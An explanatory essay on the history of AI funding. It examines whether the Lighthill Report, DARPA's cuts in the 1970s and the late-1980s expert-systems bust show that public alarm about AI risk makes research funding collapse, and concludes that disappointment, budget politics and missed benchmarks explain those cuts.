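# Do past AI winters show that alarm about AI risk causes funding to collapse?

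## What is the claim, and what evidence would support it?

An AI winter is a period when funding for and interest in artificial intelligence fall sharply. Histories of the field usually count two. They date the first to about 1974 to 1980 and link it to the Lighthill Report, a critical survey of AI for Britain's main public funder of university science. The second began in the late 1980s with the collapse of the market for expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's rules to a narrow task. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) lists the usual signs of a winter: research money becomes scarce, scientists avoid the term "AI" in their proposals, companies shut down pilot projects, and articles appear on why the technology failed.

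Since the mid-2010s, prominent scientists and business figures have warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, escape human control or wipe out humanity. Some critics reply that such public warnings, or risk alarm, will scare away the people who fund AI research. The AI winters seem to offer a precedent because funding collapsed then, but whether they support the critics depends on why it collapsed.

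In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), the historian of computing Thomas Haigh disputes that the earlier winter happened. He points out that membership of the main American computing society's special interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its deepest. Membership measures interest, though, and is weak evidence about grants. Haigh allows that the few elite laboratories that depended on military contracts may well have suffered while the wider field grew.

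### Where the term comes from

The term "AI winter" goes back to a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. AI was booming. Companies were setting up AI groups, and the US defence research agency DARPA had just begun its Strategic Computing Initiative, a large programme for military AI and computing. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the published transcript of the panel, opens with Drew McDermott of Yale describing "deep unease" among older researchers, who feared that expectations had risen too high and that this would end in disaster.

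McDermott described a worst case in which the Strategic Computing Initiative collapses within five years because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". Japan's government abandons its own big computing project, every start-up fails, the large companies lose interest, and a backlash leaves nobody able to get money for anything connected with AI. McDermott said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. He did not think the scenario likely, even in a milder form.

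Roger Schank, also of Yale, described the mechanism in more detail. He said big companies were hiring people who had read a book about AI and calling them an AI group. He predicted that these groups would produce less than their employers expected, and that the company presidents would then complain to "the Secretary of Defense level", over the heads of DARPA's staff. Schank considered the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", and the general public too. He thought the opinion of big business mattered because it helped to decide what was in and out of favour in government.

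Some panelists doubted that disappointment would reduce the field's funding. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon considered four expectations that might prove false: what AI systems could do, how much training it took to build them, how often projects would succeed, and how few mistakes the finished systems would make. In each case he expected the people who were disappointed to become better informed and carry on. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, foresaw a shakeout among companies but thought government funding would hold up and probably grow.

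Fear of AI did come up. Mitch Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, had spent part of that week answering questions from the public and was struck by people's exaggerated fears, which he called "the flip side of exaggerated expectations". They worried about surveillance, about losing their jobs to machines (he called this the "Frankenstein Anxiety") and about becoming cogs in a faceless system. He thought these fears were as strong as the inflated hopes and urged researchers to address them, but he did not suggest that they would cause the field to lose its funding. In the scenarios of Drew McDermott and Schank, disappointment with AI is enough to make funders leave.

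### The claim in its proponents' words

The argument that alarm endangers funding took shape three decades later. Its most persistent advocate has been Robert Atkinson, founder and president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation. In June 2015 ITIF held a panel on whether superintelligent computers threaten humanity. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should start at once, but warned that dwelling on "doomsday scenarios" could cut off research funding or cause a backlash that would halt progress. The news site InsideSources reported that he also told the panel that the country should be doubling or tripling AI research, and that apocalyptic talk led in "the exact opposite direction".

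Atkinson's fellow panellists did not oppose AI research. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that whether AI became a threat depended on what people did about it, and that far too little work was going into preventing one. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, said that even a five per cent chance of AI wiping out the human race would be an enormous matter. Neither man addressed Atkinson's prediction about money, since a warning can be true and still frighten off funders.

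In December 2015 ITIF named "alarmists" who tout an AI apocalypse among the ten nominees for its Luddite Award, an annual prize for what it regards as the year's worst anti-technology ideas. Gizmodo quoted Atkinson's explanation that the "negative campaign" against AI could "dry up funding for AI research", except for money spent on learning how to control it. He was therefore worried partly about a shift of money from building AI to controlling it, which could happen without any fall in total funding.

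In January 2016, ITIF announced that the alarmists had won a public vote with 27 per cent. It argued that panic could hold back AI "by discouraging more robust public and private investment". Atkinson added that doomsday talk "spooks policymakers and the public", and so was likely to erode support for research. He also acknowledged the irony that Elon Musk, whom he considered one of the chief offenders, was investing as much in AI research as almost anyone.

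Russell had already replied with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), they wrote that AI had "enjoyed more investment than ever before" in the two years since the debate heated up. Their main example was OpenAI, a new research organisation with a billion dollars in backing, much of it from Musk. They also accused Atkinson of suggesting that researchers should hide risks to humanity for fear of losing money.

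Their point about investment is a fair objection to any prediction of imminent collapse. It is a weaker objection to what ITIF wrote in January 2016, because investment can break records and still be less "robust" than it would have been without the warnings. Two years of growth are also weak evidence against a slower reaction. OpenAI is an odd example for either side, since one of the people raising the alarm was funding it. It does show that a person can fear AI and still fund it, perhaps because of that fear.

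Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose business depends on AI spending, has since become a better-known advocate of the claim. In a podcast interview in January 2026, he complained that ninety per cent of the messaging was about the end of the world and pessimism. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* and TechSpot both reported that he thought this was "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer" and more useful. That September he called the warnings irresponsible and unscientific in an interview described in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). He also put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero, according to Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*. The January remark is the clearest of these statements that alarm deters investors, but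 Huang offered it as an impression and named no investor who had held back.

### Who cites the winters?

Hardly anyone openly cites past AI winters as evidence that alarm about AI risk causes funding to collapse. ITIF's account of the June 2015 panel, its award announcement and Atkinson's June 2016 summary of what he considered myths about AI do not mention AI winters. The omission from the 2016 summary is a little surprising, because Atkinson thanks Roger Schank there for his input, and Schank had sat on the 1984 panel. Talk of funds "drying up" recalls the winters, but neither Atkinson nor Huang, in his complaint about investment, names an episode in which alarm had that effect.

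Writers who discuss the winters by name tend to blame disappointment. Haigh (2024), in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, attributes the slump of the late 1980s to a bubble of hype, meaning promises that AI would soon do more than it could. Senator draws a similar lesson from the same period and tells researchers to be careful about their claims. Atkinson himself used the "hype cycle" to consider a possible slump in *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble* (2026). In that model, which does not involve fear, inflated expectations give way to a "trough of disillusionment" before a technology finds its uses.

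Senator comes closest to connecting AI risk with a loss of funding. He worries that companies racing one another will deploy large AI models without understanding the risks, causing a disaster that brings heavy-handed regulation and "a drying up of funding". In this scenario, though, the disaster causes the loss of funding, so a warning that prevented the disaster would protect the funding. Russell and Tegmark argued similarly in 2015 that failures of control could dent public confidence and slow research.

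### Three versions of the claim

"Alarm will cause funding to collapse" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

In the simplest version of the claim, funders hear that AI may be catastrophic, become frightened, and decide not to fund it. Atkinson predicted this in 2015, and Huang described it in January 2026. If this version is right, funding should fall, or grow more slowly, fairly soon after prominent warnings, and at least some funders should give danger as a reason.

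In the restriction version of the claim, warnings lead lawmakers to pass rules that make AI slower or costlier to develop, and investors respond to those rules. Atkinson (2016), in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths*, saw "a real risk that policymakers will seek to retard its progress". *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), from the same think tank, ITIF, urged governments to hold off on new laws aimed at generative AI until the panic had passed. *Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, a viewpoint in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, raises a related worry that talk of machines escaping control could distort public policy and delay useful applications. Evidence for this version would have to include an actual restriction, or a credible threat of one, that came after the warning and before the loss of funding. Restrictions need not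 cause such a loss. Russell and Tegmark pointed out that biology and chemistry continued to flourish after the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Those bans left most research alone, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of a broad limit on AI development.

The exaggeration version is less direct, and it has no obvious proponent. Warning that AI may soon overpower humanity also implies that AI will soon be extraordinarily capable. Investors may put in money because of that implication, then leave when the systems fall short, as they would after any other hype. Some critics of the AI industry support part of this account. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) holds that fears of existential risk have done as much as anything to "prop up and speed along" the industry. That would explain why funding rises, but not why it later falls. The fall requires investors to be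 disappointed, which would happen only if the warnings were wrong about what AI can do.

The fright version therefore predicts that funding will decline once the warnings spread, while the exaggeration version predicts that it will rise and then fall. So a boom that follows a wave of alarm is not evidence against the exaggeration version until the boom has ended.

### A test for past cases

A past AI winter is a precedent only if there was alarm about AI risk before the funding cuts, the people who made the cuts acted on that alarm, and the funding would not have collapsed anyway.

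The claim is about alarm that AI could cause a catastrophe. Fear of unemployment or surveillance, which Waldrop encountered in 1984, is different, although a generous reading might count it as a weaker form of the same alarm. Fear of a foreign rival does not count, because it tends to increase funding. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how warnings about Japanese computing helped bring American money into AI in the early 1980s.

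The best evidence of whether funders acted on the alarm is what they wrote when they made the decision, including the terms on which they commissioned a review, their correspondence and their budget papers. Published justifications are weaker evidence, since an agency may have reasons it prefers not to publish. Evidence for the restriction version would be a law or rule and funders who responded to it. The exaggeration version is harder to check because funders would also complain of broken promises after ordinary hype. Supporting it would therefore also require evidence that people sounding the alarm had helped raise expectations, and not just researchers and companies with something to sell.

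The last question is what would have happened without the alarm. If an agency was cutting its whole budget, or a programme had missed its targets, and that was enough to end the funding, then alarm made no difference, even if someone involved in the decision was alarmed. A common cause is more likely if neighbouring fields lost money at the same time and nobody was calling them dangerous. The same reasoning applies when funding rises, because it might have risen faster without the warnings.

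If no alarm about AI risk preceded an AI winter, that winter cannot serve as a precedent for the claim. It does not show that alarm is harmless either, because there was no alarm whose effect on funding could be observed.

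## Why did Britain cut AI research after the Lighthill Report?

By 1971 the Science Research Council (SRC) was receiving more and more applications for AI research. On 20 September that year its chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, about the field. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses the papers of Lighthill and others to reconstruct what followed. He finds that the SRC gave Lighthill early guidance on the direction of his report, which was supposed to be independent.

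Lighthill had never worked on AI. He spent thirty-nine days on his report and sent it to Flowers on 23 March 1972. The SRC published it in 1973 without his comments on particular British projects. The published volume, the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), also includes responses from four researchers.

### What Lighthill objected to

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at specific tasks such as reading printed characters, assembling products or working in dangerous places. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system so that biologists and psychologists could test their theories. Category B was the bridge between them. Lighthill called it "Building Robots", but he also included chess and conversational programs because they imitated human abilities without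 doing a useful job or explaining how the brain works.

Lighthill thought automation and brain modelling had both made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped, and he expected more from each. He objected to the research meant to connect the two. Without it, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field, since automation had more in common with engineering, and brain modelling with biology, than they had with each other.

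Lighthill based part of his case on failed predictions. Most of the researchers who had entered the field with high hopes around 1950 and 1960 now admitted to disappointment. He wrote that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted" and that the best chess programs played at the level of a good English county club player. Yet "able and respected scientists" still wrote to him that an all-purpose machine intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill thought it wise to compare earlier predictions with the results before believing these.

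He also had a technical explanation for the failures, which he called the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program has three options at each step and must find the sequence of steps that solves a problem. There are 27 possible sequences of three steps (3 × 3 × 3), 59,049 of ten steps, and nearly 3.5 billion of twenty. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need about an hour for the twenty-step problem and six and a half years for a thirty-step one. Making it a thousand times faster would only let it handle about six more steps in the same time. Lighthill therefore did not expect methods that worked on a table top of toy blocks to work on real-world problems.

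Programs could avoid much of the search if they had enough knowledge of the subject. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, gave the example of DENDRAL, an American program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. One compound had 11,428,365 conceivable arrangements of its atoms. The program's knowledge of chemistry, applied to one kind of measurement, cut these to 22,366, and data from a second kind left only one. Lighthill admired DENDRAL too, but it succeeded because people had supplied it with detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, and he took this as evidence that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever".

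The responses were mixed. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wanted the B to stand for basic research, which he defined as the study of how any intelligent behaviour is possible. He pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that finding ways round it was a large part of their work. Donald Michie, who ran a large AI laboratory at Edinburgh, compared robots to the wind tunnels that engineers use to test theories of flight. He also complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, also largely agreed but defended the use of programs to study human thought.

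Even AI's defenders conceded some points. Sutherland thought much of Britain's basic AI research was about seven years behind the main American laboratories and advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, on it at once. John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, argued in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill had missed the field's main purpose, but admitted that some researchers had published predictions that failed. He wished that people with grand new schemes would express their hopes "in a more guarded form". The dispute was about whether basic AI research was good science and whether it would ever work.

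### Why the SRC wanted the report

Lighthill made no costed recommendations, but he predicted that if the bridge work kept failing, it would lose prestige and that "a diminution of funding will ultimately follow". The SRC could make that prediction come true, and according to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report. American researchers protested, and in May 1973 Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten others wrote to Flowers.

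British AI research continued after the cut. Edinburgh set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence in 1974, with a separate unit for Michie. But Williams (2024), in a history of AI at the university, describes the years after the report as lean. By 1979 the department had only four academic staff.

Historians disagree about what shaped the report. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Haigh, who doubts that the 1970s were a winter at all, argues that the SRC commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Although the SRC steered Lighthill early on, Agar puts more weight on Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. In the early 1950s, for example, Lighthill delayed for sixteen months a pioneering paper on the sound made by moving air so that he could rewrite it for engine designers.

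These explanations are compatible, since Haigh's concerns why the SRC wanted a report and Agar's helps to explain which work Lighthill condemned. A mathematician with his views would probably have criticized the bridge category harshly without any prompting. Haigh's account is harder to confirm because it depends on the SRC's private intentions, but a letter Lighthill wrote in 1982 gives it some support. In it he recalled that his report had allowed Edinburgh's main AI work to proceed "very satisfactorily while Michie moved to the sidelines". By then he regarded Michie's loss of influence as one of the report's benefits, though this does not prove that the SRC had planned it in 1971.

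The SRC also had more ordinary worries. Bushell describes its concern that British AI was not producing the promised results, just as Edinburgh and Sussex were pressing for expensive American computers. Members of Michie's department at Edinburgh were quarrelling over administration and access to equipment, and the university was considering moving Longuet-Higgins's group out of the department. These problems would have given a funder reason to hesitate even if nobody had thought AI could be dangerous.

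### Was anyone afraid of AI?

Some people had imagined that AI could be dangerous. But the British cuts are a precedent only if alarm about AI risk came first, the funders acted on it, and they would not have cut the money otherwise.

Leading researchers were discussing the possibility of an AI takeover. In *Nature* in February 1973, Michie reported a 1972 poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to AI. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected AI to enhance human intellectual and cultural life. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they were roughly divided between expecting human-level AI in twenty years, in fifty years and in more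 than fifty. Some of those who considered takeover a substantial risk may therefore have thought it was a long way off. Michie did not say how he chose the sixty-seven or how many of them skipped the takeover question, so the poll is only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

Michie had already used the same questionnaire at a meeting he organised in June 1972, which the Rockefeller Foundation hosted at Villa Serbelloni in Italy. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, used archives to study what the ten participants discussed. They worried that people would hand decisions over to machines and lose control of systems too complex to understand. They also foresaw AI helping "political megalomaniacs" and countries competing ruthlessly to develop it. They suggested precautions, including state monitoring of access to large databases and more research on programs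 that could understand other programs. But they did not propose slowing AI research, and they all signed a conclusion that the field needed more time to develop.

Nothing in Lighthill's published survey suggests that worries about AI risk influenced him. He discusses superhuman AI only as an example of the forecasts he distrusts. He mentions *Frankenstein* to illustrate the long fascination with artificial beings that he thought made robots a popular subject. His closest remark to a safety concern is that it will always be hard to establish that a program for economic planning must produce acceptable plans. He says this while describing the long-term aims of automation, which he wanted to continue. His support for automation would be odd if he had been frightened of AI, since its purpose was to replace people and he counted guided missiles among its achievements.

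The SRC also had Lighthill's unpublished comments on British projects, and it could have had fears that he did not share, but there is little sign of such fears in the reasons historians have found for its doubts. The timing also counts against the claim, because Flowers wrote to Lighthill nine months before the Serbelloni meeting and Lighthill submitted his report three months before it. The meeting and the poll could have influenced what the SRC did next, but not its decision to commission the report or Lighthill's conclusions. Some speculation about AI risk was older. The papers that Michie chose for Serbelloni included one from 1966 in which the mathematician Jack Good raised the possibility that an "ultraintelligent" machine would make the human race redundant. Good is among the people whose work or advice Lighthill acknowledged, so Lighthill may well have known of the idea, but he did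 not mention it.

In one of the responses, Longuet-Higgins did end with a warning. He feared that advanced automation, if it developed without regard to the study of human thought, was "more than likely to inflict multiple injuries on human society". He did not describe the injuries. He was warning about the automation that Lighthill approved of, and arguing for more attention to human thought. A funder who took the warning seriously would have had a reason to support some of the research that Lighthill wanted to cut.

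### Did the threat to funding soften the warnings?

Powell's archival work suggests that the threat to funding may have changed how researchers talked about risk, rather than the other way around. In April 1971 Michie planned a meeting on "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher", which was to cover threats such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own intellects. By June 1972 the title referred to "social implications", and the participants were also discussing benefits, including help for artists and advances in science. Between those dates, Michie had learned that Lighthill's report was likely to move money away from his research. Powell concludes that the need to defend the field might have changed Michie's priorities, and that concern about funding helps to explain the group's muted conclusion.

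The order of events fits her explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial, and a discussion of a technology's social effects might include its benefits anyway. Powell also gives another reason why the group was reluctant to act. McCarthy told the participants that it was "too early to speculate", and he expected AI to help people understand the consequences of different policies. Even if worry about money made Michie more cautious in June 1972, he continued to raise the subject of risk afterwards. He published the takeover figures when his laboratory's future was in doubt, and later sought £4,000 for a two-year study of AI's social implications.

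The exaggeration version of the claim, in which warnings raise expectations that AI then fails to meet, has slightly more support. Michie took the risk of takeover seriously and was also optimistic about how soon primitive forms of general machine intelligence could be built. The forecasts Lighthill dismissed were of the kind that makes a takeover imaginable. But the scientists who wrote to him offered them as "awe-inspiring possibilities", and the failures he described in translation, speech recognition and robotics followed from researchers' hopes for their own methods. Those hopes are hard to blame on people who were warning about AI.

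The discussion of takeover took place among specialists, at a small meeting and in a scientific journal, so it is little evidence of how funders would respond to a loud public alarm. But the affair reached television in June 1973, when Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, in the BBC's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (1973). The programme listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, presents the question as whether computers could give robots anything like human intelligence. McCarthy's notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), begin by defending AI as the study of "intellectual mechanisms" in their own right. Viewers who believed Lighthill would have concluded that there was no general-purpose robot to fear.

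### How the money came back

Britain's next big AI programme came almost a decade later. In September 1982 the SRC, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a new label that avoided the term "artificial intelligence". It referred to programs that rely on a large store of knowledge about their subject. The work proposed at the meeting became part of the Alvey programme, a £350 million computing effort that brought universities and companies together. Only part of the money was for AI.

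Lighthill praised the Alvey programme, which tied research to the needs of industry. This fits Agar's account of Lighthill's motives. In his letter of November 1982, Lighthill was still complaining about people who wanted AI "to dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry, which was not prospering as the neurosciences were.

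## Why did American money for AI shrink in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s?

In the 1960s American AI research depended heavily on one funder, the defence research agency ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972). It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, mostly at MIT and Stanford. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Haigh describes how it backed well-connected groups without competitive review or demands for particular results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT. He gave MIT large sums, went back there to run a laboratory that ARPA funded, and then returned to ARPA to run the office again. This system gave a few laboratories plenty of money but left them vulnerable to a change of attitude at one agency.

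### Congress changes the terms

The mood changed because of the Vietnam War. The Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana, barred the Defense Department from funding basic research unless it had a direct and apparent military use. Haigh dates this restriction to 1973, but the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) identifies the statute as Public Law 91-121, which Congress passed on 19 November 1969. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's big computing programme of the 1980s. The Defense Department kept its stricter policies anyway, and in 1972 Congress added the word "Defense" to the agency's name as a reminder of its purpose. Congress passed the amendment nearly two years before Britain's Science Research Council first wrote to Lighthill about AI, so his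 report cannot have inspired it.

Mansfield thought that the Defense Department was out of control and should stick to its main business, leaving basic research to civilian agencies. Many people also disliked how much the military dominated university science. Both were fears of military power, and the amendment covered every field the department funded. It pushed researchers towards weapons and command systems, which someone who feared AI itself would have been unlikely to want. Larry Roberts, who ran the department's computing office at the time, recalled that its submissions to Congress on AI now emphasised the "possible impact" over the theory.

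Pressure on AI research grew when George Heilmeier became DARPA's director in 1975. He wanted to know what was new in each proposal, how he would measure success and what the milestones were. A group of AI researchers told him that his job was to get money to good people without asking questions. Heilmeier refused, and later said they had wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He cut basic research in AI, but he supported a simulated naval command centre and the development of computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language AI researchers favoured.

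The National Research Council also says the Lighthill Report contributed to DARPA's scepticism and to a shift of money out of robotics. But Saul Amarel, who later ran the computing office, said the report "didn't affect this country".

### The end of the speech programme

The best-known programme to lose funding aimed to make computers understand continuous speech. Roberts began it in 1971 with $3 million a year for five years, and he intended to follow it with another five. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers recommended an easier target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, with only a few speakers and little background noise.

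At the end of the five years, HARPY, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But nobody had settled the details of the test beforehand, and some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the research programme had failed. The agency did not fund the second five years. Licklider thought that the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Roland and Shiman agree with the managers and write that Heilmeier cut speech research because it missed its benchmarks.

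Hype may have contributed to this decision, since a manager who remembered Roberts's figure of 10,000 words would have been disappointed by even a successful 1,000-word system. The dispute was about how well the programs worked. When DARPA resumed large-scale work on speech recognition in 1984, its managers and researchers agreed on the tests beforehand.

### How much did the laboratories lose?

Haigh's case against a first AI winter rests largely on membership of the American computing society's AI group, which grew much faster than the society as a whole and by mid-1978 included one in eleven of the society's members. But he also points out that the big handshake contracts only ever went to a few elite laboratories, so thousands of people elsewhere could join the group even while MIT lost a grant.

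The National Research Council finds that DARPA's AI funding to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much" as the agency tightened its management around 1970, though it wanted more reports and more tangible results. Under Heilmeier, the computing office's total budget stagnated. Basic research received about 60 per cent of that budget at the start of the decade and applied research 40 per cent, but by the late 1970s those shares had roughly swapped. A laboratory that wanted to study the theory of intelligence could therefore lose a good deal of funding even if the office's total budget hardly changed.

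DARPA's overall funding was also falling. Heilmeier's successor told Congress in 1981 that it had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976, after adjusting for inflation. AI would probably have lost some money in those years regardless of what its researchers had promised or what anyone feared. But the promises did make AI funding harder to defend. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that well within twenty-five years machines would be able to replace people in any function in an organisation.

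### Alarm in the 1970s

Automation caused a public scare in the early 1960s, mostly about jobs. In 1964 campaigners petitioned President Johnson about the risks of "cybernation", and he set up a national commission. According to an essay in Technology's Stories, these fears were fading by the late 1960s, as it became clear that AI's pioneers had made promises they could not keep. ARPA began to cut its AI funding after that. If this is right, disappointment with AI reduced both the fear and the funding.

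The possibility of losing control of AI did come up in discussions of ARPA's support. In May 1973 John McCarthy of Stanford wrote a memorandum for a meeting about that support, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that people would be able to stop AI from "getting out of hand" if they wanted to, and that it was less dangerous in this respect than nuclear or biological technology. He saw little that anyone could or should do about it yet, since methods of control would have to come from a better understanding of intelligence. McCarthy evidently thought the worry deserved an answer, but he gave it only two short paragraphs. He spent most of the memorandum on the difficulty of the science and its "disappointingly slow" progress, the weakness that Heilmeier would later attack.

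Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a much more prominent warning in 1976. *Computer Power and Human Reason* argued that people should not hand some decisions, such as a judge's, over to computers, even if computers can make them. He also criticised research on speech recognition, partly because he feared it would make it easier to eavesdrop on people. DARPA dropped its speech programme the same year, but Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment seven years earlier, and Heilmeier had taken over in 1975 and demanded practical results. The surviving argument about the speech programme concerns its test scores. Weizenbaum's objection was also mainly moral, about what computers would do to human judgement, and only loosely resembles a warning of catastrophe.

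Weizenbaum's book may have influenced researchers more than funders. In a lecture, *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh suggests that criticism from Weizenbaum and others was part of why the field turned from general methods of reasoning to representing knowledge.

### The expert-systems boom

That turn produced the expert systems of the 1980s. Programmers interviewed a specialist and wrote down what they learned as rules that stated what to conclude under certain conditions. A part of the program called the inference engine applied the rules one after another until it reached an answer. In principle, a company could reuse the engine with rules for a different job, and start-ups began to sell engines without rules, known as shells.

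The best advertisement for the method was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon delivered to the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1980. It worked out how to configure a computer to meet each customer's order. The first version had 480 rules, and DEC later boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, one start-up's founder remembered new companies forming at "what seemed like one a week". Federal funding for AI research also rose, from about $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council.

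Expert systems first ran into trouble because they relied entirely on rules that people had to write and keep up to date. McCarthy called such programs "brittle" because a small advance in knowledge or change in practice could make them useless. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few companies could afford anything similar, especially as a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Firms that had bought the software to replace scarce experts had to hire these specialists to maintain it.

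Changes in hardware made things worse for the start-ups, and customers had ample reason to stop buying even if they had no fear of AI. Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, very expensive computers with processors designed for the Lisp language. General-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others soon became powerful enough to do the same work, and programmers wrote expert-system shells for cheaper machines. The market for Lisp machines collapsed. Customers also wanted AI software that worked with their existing systems. General Motors, which had invested in the start-up Teknowledge, insisted that the company write its expert systems in the common language C.

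### DARPA's retreat

DARPA had invested in the same technology through its Strategic Computing Initiative. It promised expert systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 rules a second, when existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. It also paid Teknowledge and another start-up, IntelliCorp, to develop general-purpose shells that its military projects could share. Both companies produced something useful, but neither delivered the general tool DARPA wanted.

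The initiative's first big loss of money had little to do with those failures. In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. The act and an earlier cut by Congress reduced the combined budget of DARPA's computing offices from $244.5 million in January 1986 to $169.4 million in July. AI's share of Strategic Computing fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, while research on new computer designs lost more than a third of its budget. DARPA's leaders were also more interested in other projects, including a plane that could fly into the stratosphere, which received $100 million in 1987.

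The cuts reached AI after Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over the computing office in late 1987. Schwartz had already written that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks, not through any general principle of intelligence. He compared pursuing AI with existing methods to rowing to the moon, which would fail however many people rowed. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and he stopped funding the autonomous land vehicle, the initiative's showpiece.

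Schwartz did not cut everything. He gave more money to speech recognition, which was making good progress, and to a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon. An official worried about autonomous machines would be unlikely to increase funding for that van. Roland and Shiman write that Schwartz did not share the "philosophical misgivings" of Weizenbaum and other leading critics. He thought AI was possible in theory and promising, but he also thought computers were too slow and the basic ideas too weak.

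Total federal funding for AI research was still rising in 1988, the last year in the National Research Council's figures, even though AI companies were already in trouble. DARPA's spending on basic AI research, however, had dropped from $44 million to $36 million. DARPA let Strategic Computing lapse in June 1993, after spending just over a billion dollars on it.

### The campaign against military AI

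The late 1980s are a better test of the claim than the 1970s because organised public alarm came before the cuts. It came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which began as an electronic discussion list at a Xerox laboratory in 1981 and became a formal organisation in March 1983. Its members feared that computers controlling nuclear weapons would start a war by mistake. Their main target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield, but they also accused Strategic Computing of working towards "killer robots". They asked who would write the rules for when a robot tank should fire, and how it would recognise women and children in its path.

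This was close to today's alarm about AI risk, since it concerned catastrophe and the loss of human control. Unlike many later critics, the campaigners thought AI was too weak. Severo Ornstein, one of the group's leading figures, said the field had been "full of false promises and hype". He and Terry Winograd, a well-known AI researcher, argued that computers were too unreliable to trust with such decisions.

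The campaign does not seem to have cost the programme money. Roland and Shiman report that the group's opposition improved the initiative's standing in the Pentagon, where officers, like the campaigners, saw walking war machines in the plans, but liked the idea. Congress approved the initiative in December 1983, and a senior congressional aide had urged DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it requested for the first year. In the summer of 1986 DARPA added a project on "smart weapons", including a pilotless aircraft that would find and attack targets far behind enemy lines. The campaigners had predicted that DARPA's research on autonomous vehicles would lead to something like this.

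The deficit cuts did not follow the campaigners' priorities either. Reagan exempted their main target, the Strategic Defense Initiative, so other military programmes had to absorb its share of the cuts. The Senate Armed Services Committee's motives are harder to interpret. It recommended removing $42 million from the $142 million requested for Strategic Computing in 1986, though sympathetic senators got the money restored. A worried senator could have had the campaign in mind, but Roland and Shiman attribute that year's cuts to the deficit and to several years of rapid military growth.

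DARPA commissioned the history, later withdrew funding for it, and never gave the historians complete access to its files, so they could have missed a worry that was kept private. Still, they interviewed many of the people involved and covered the campaign in some detail. If the campaign had helped to bring down the programme, they would have had good reason to say so.

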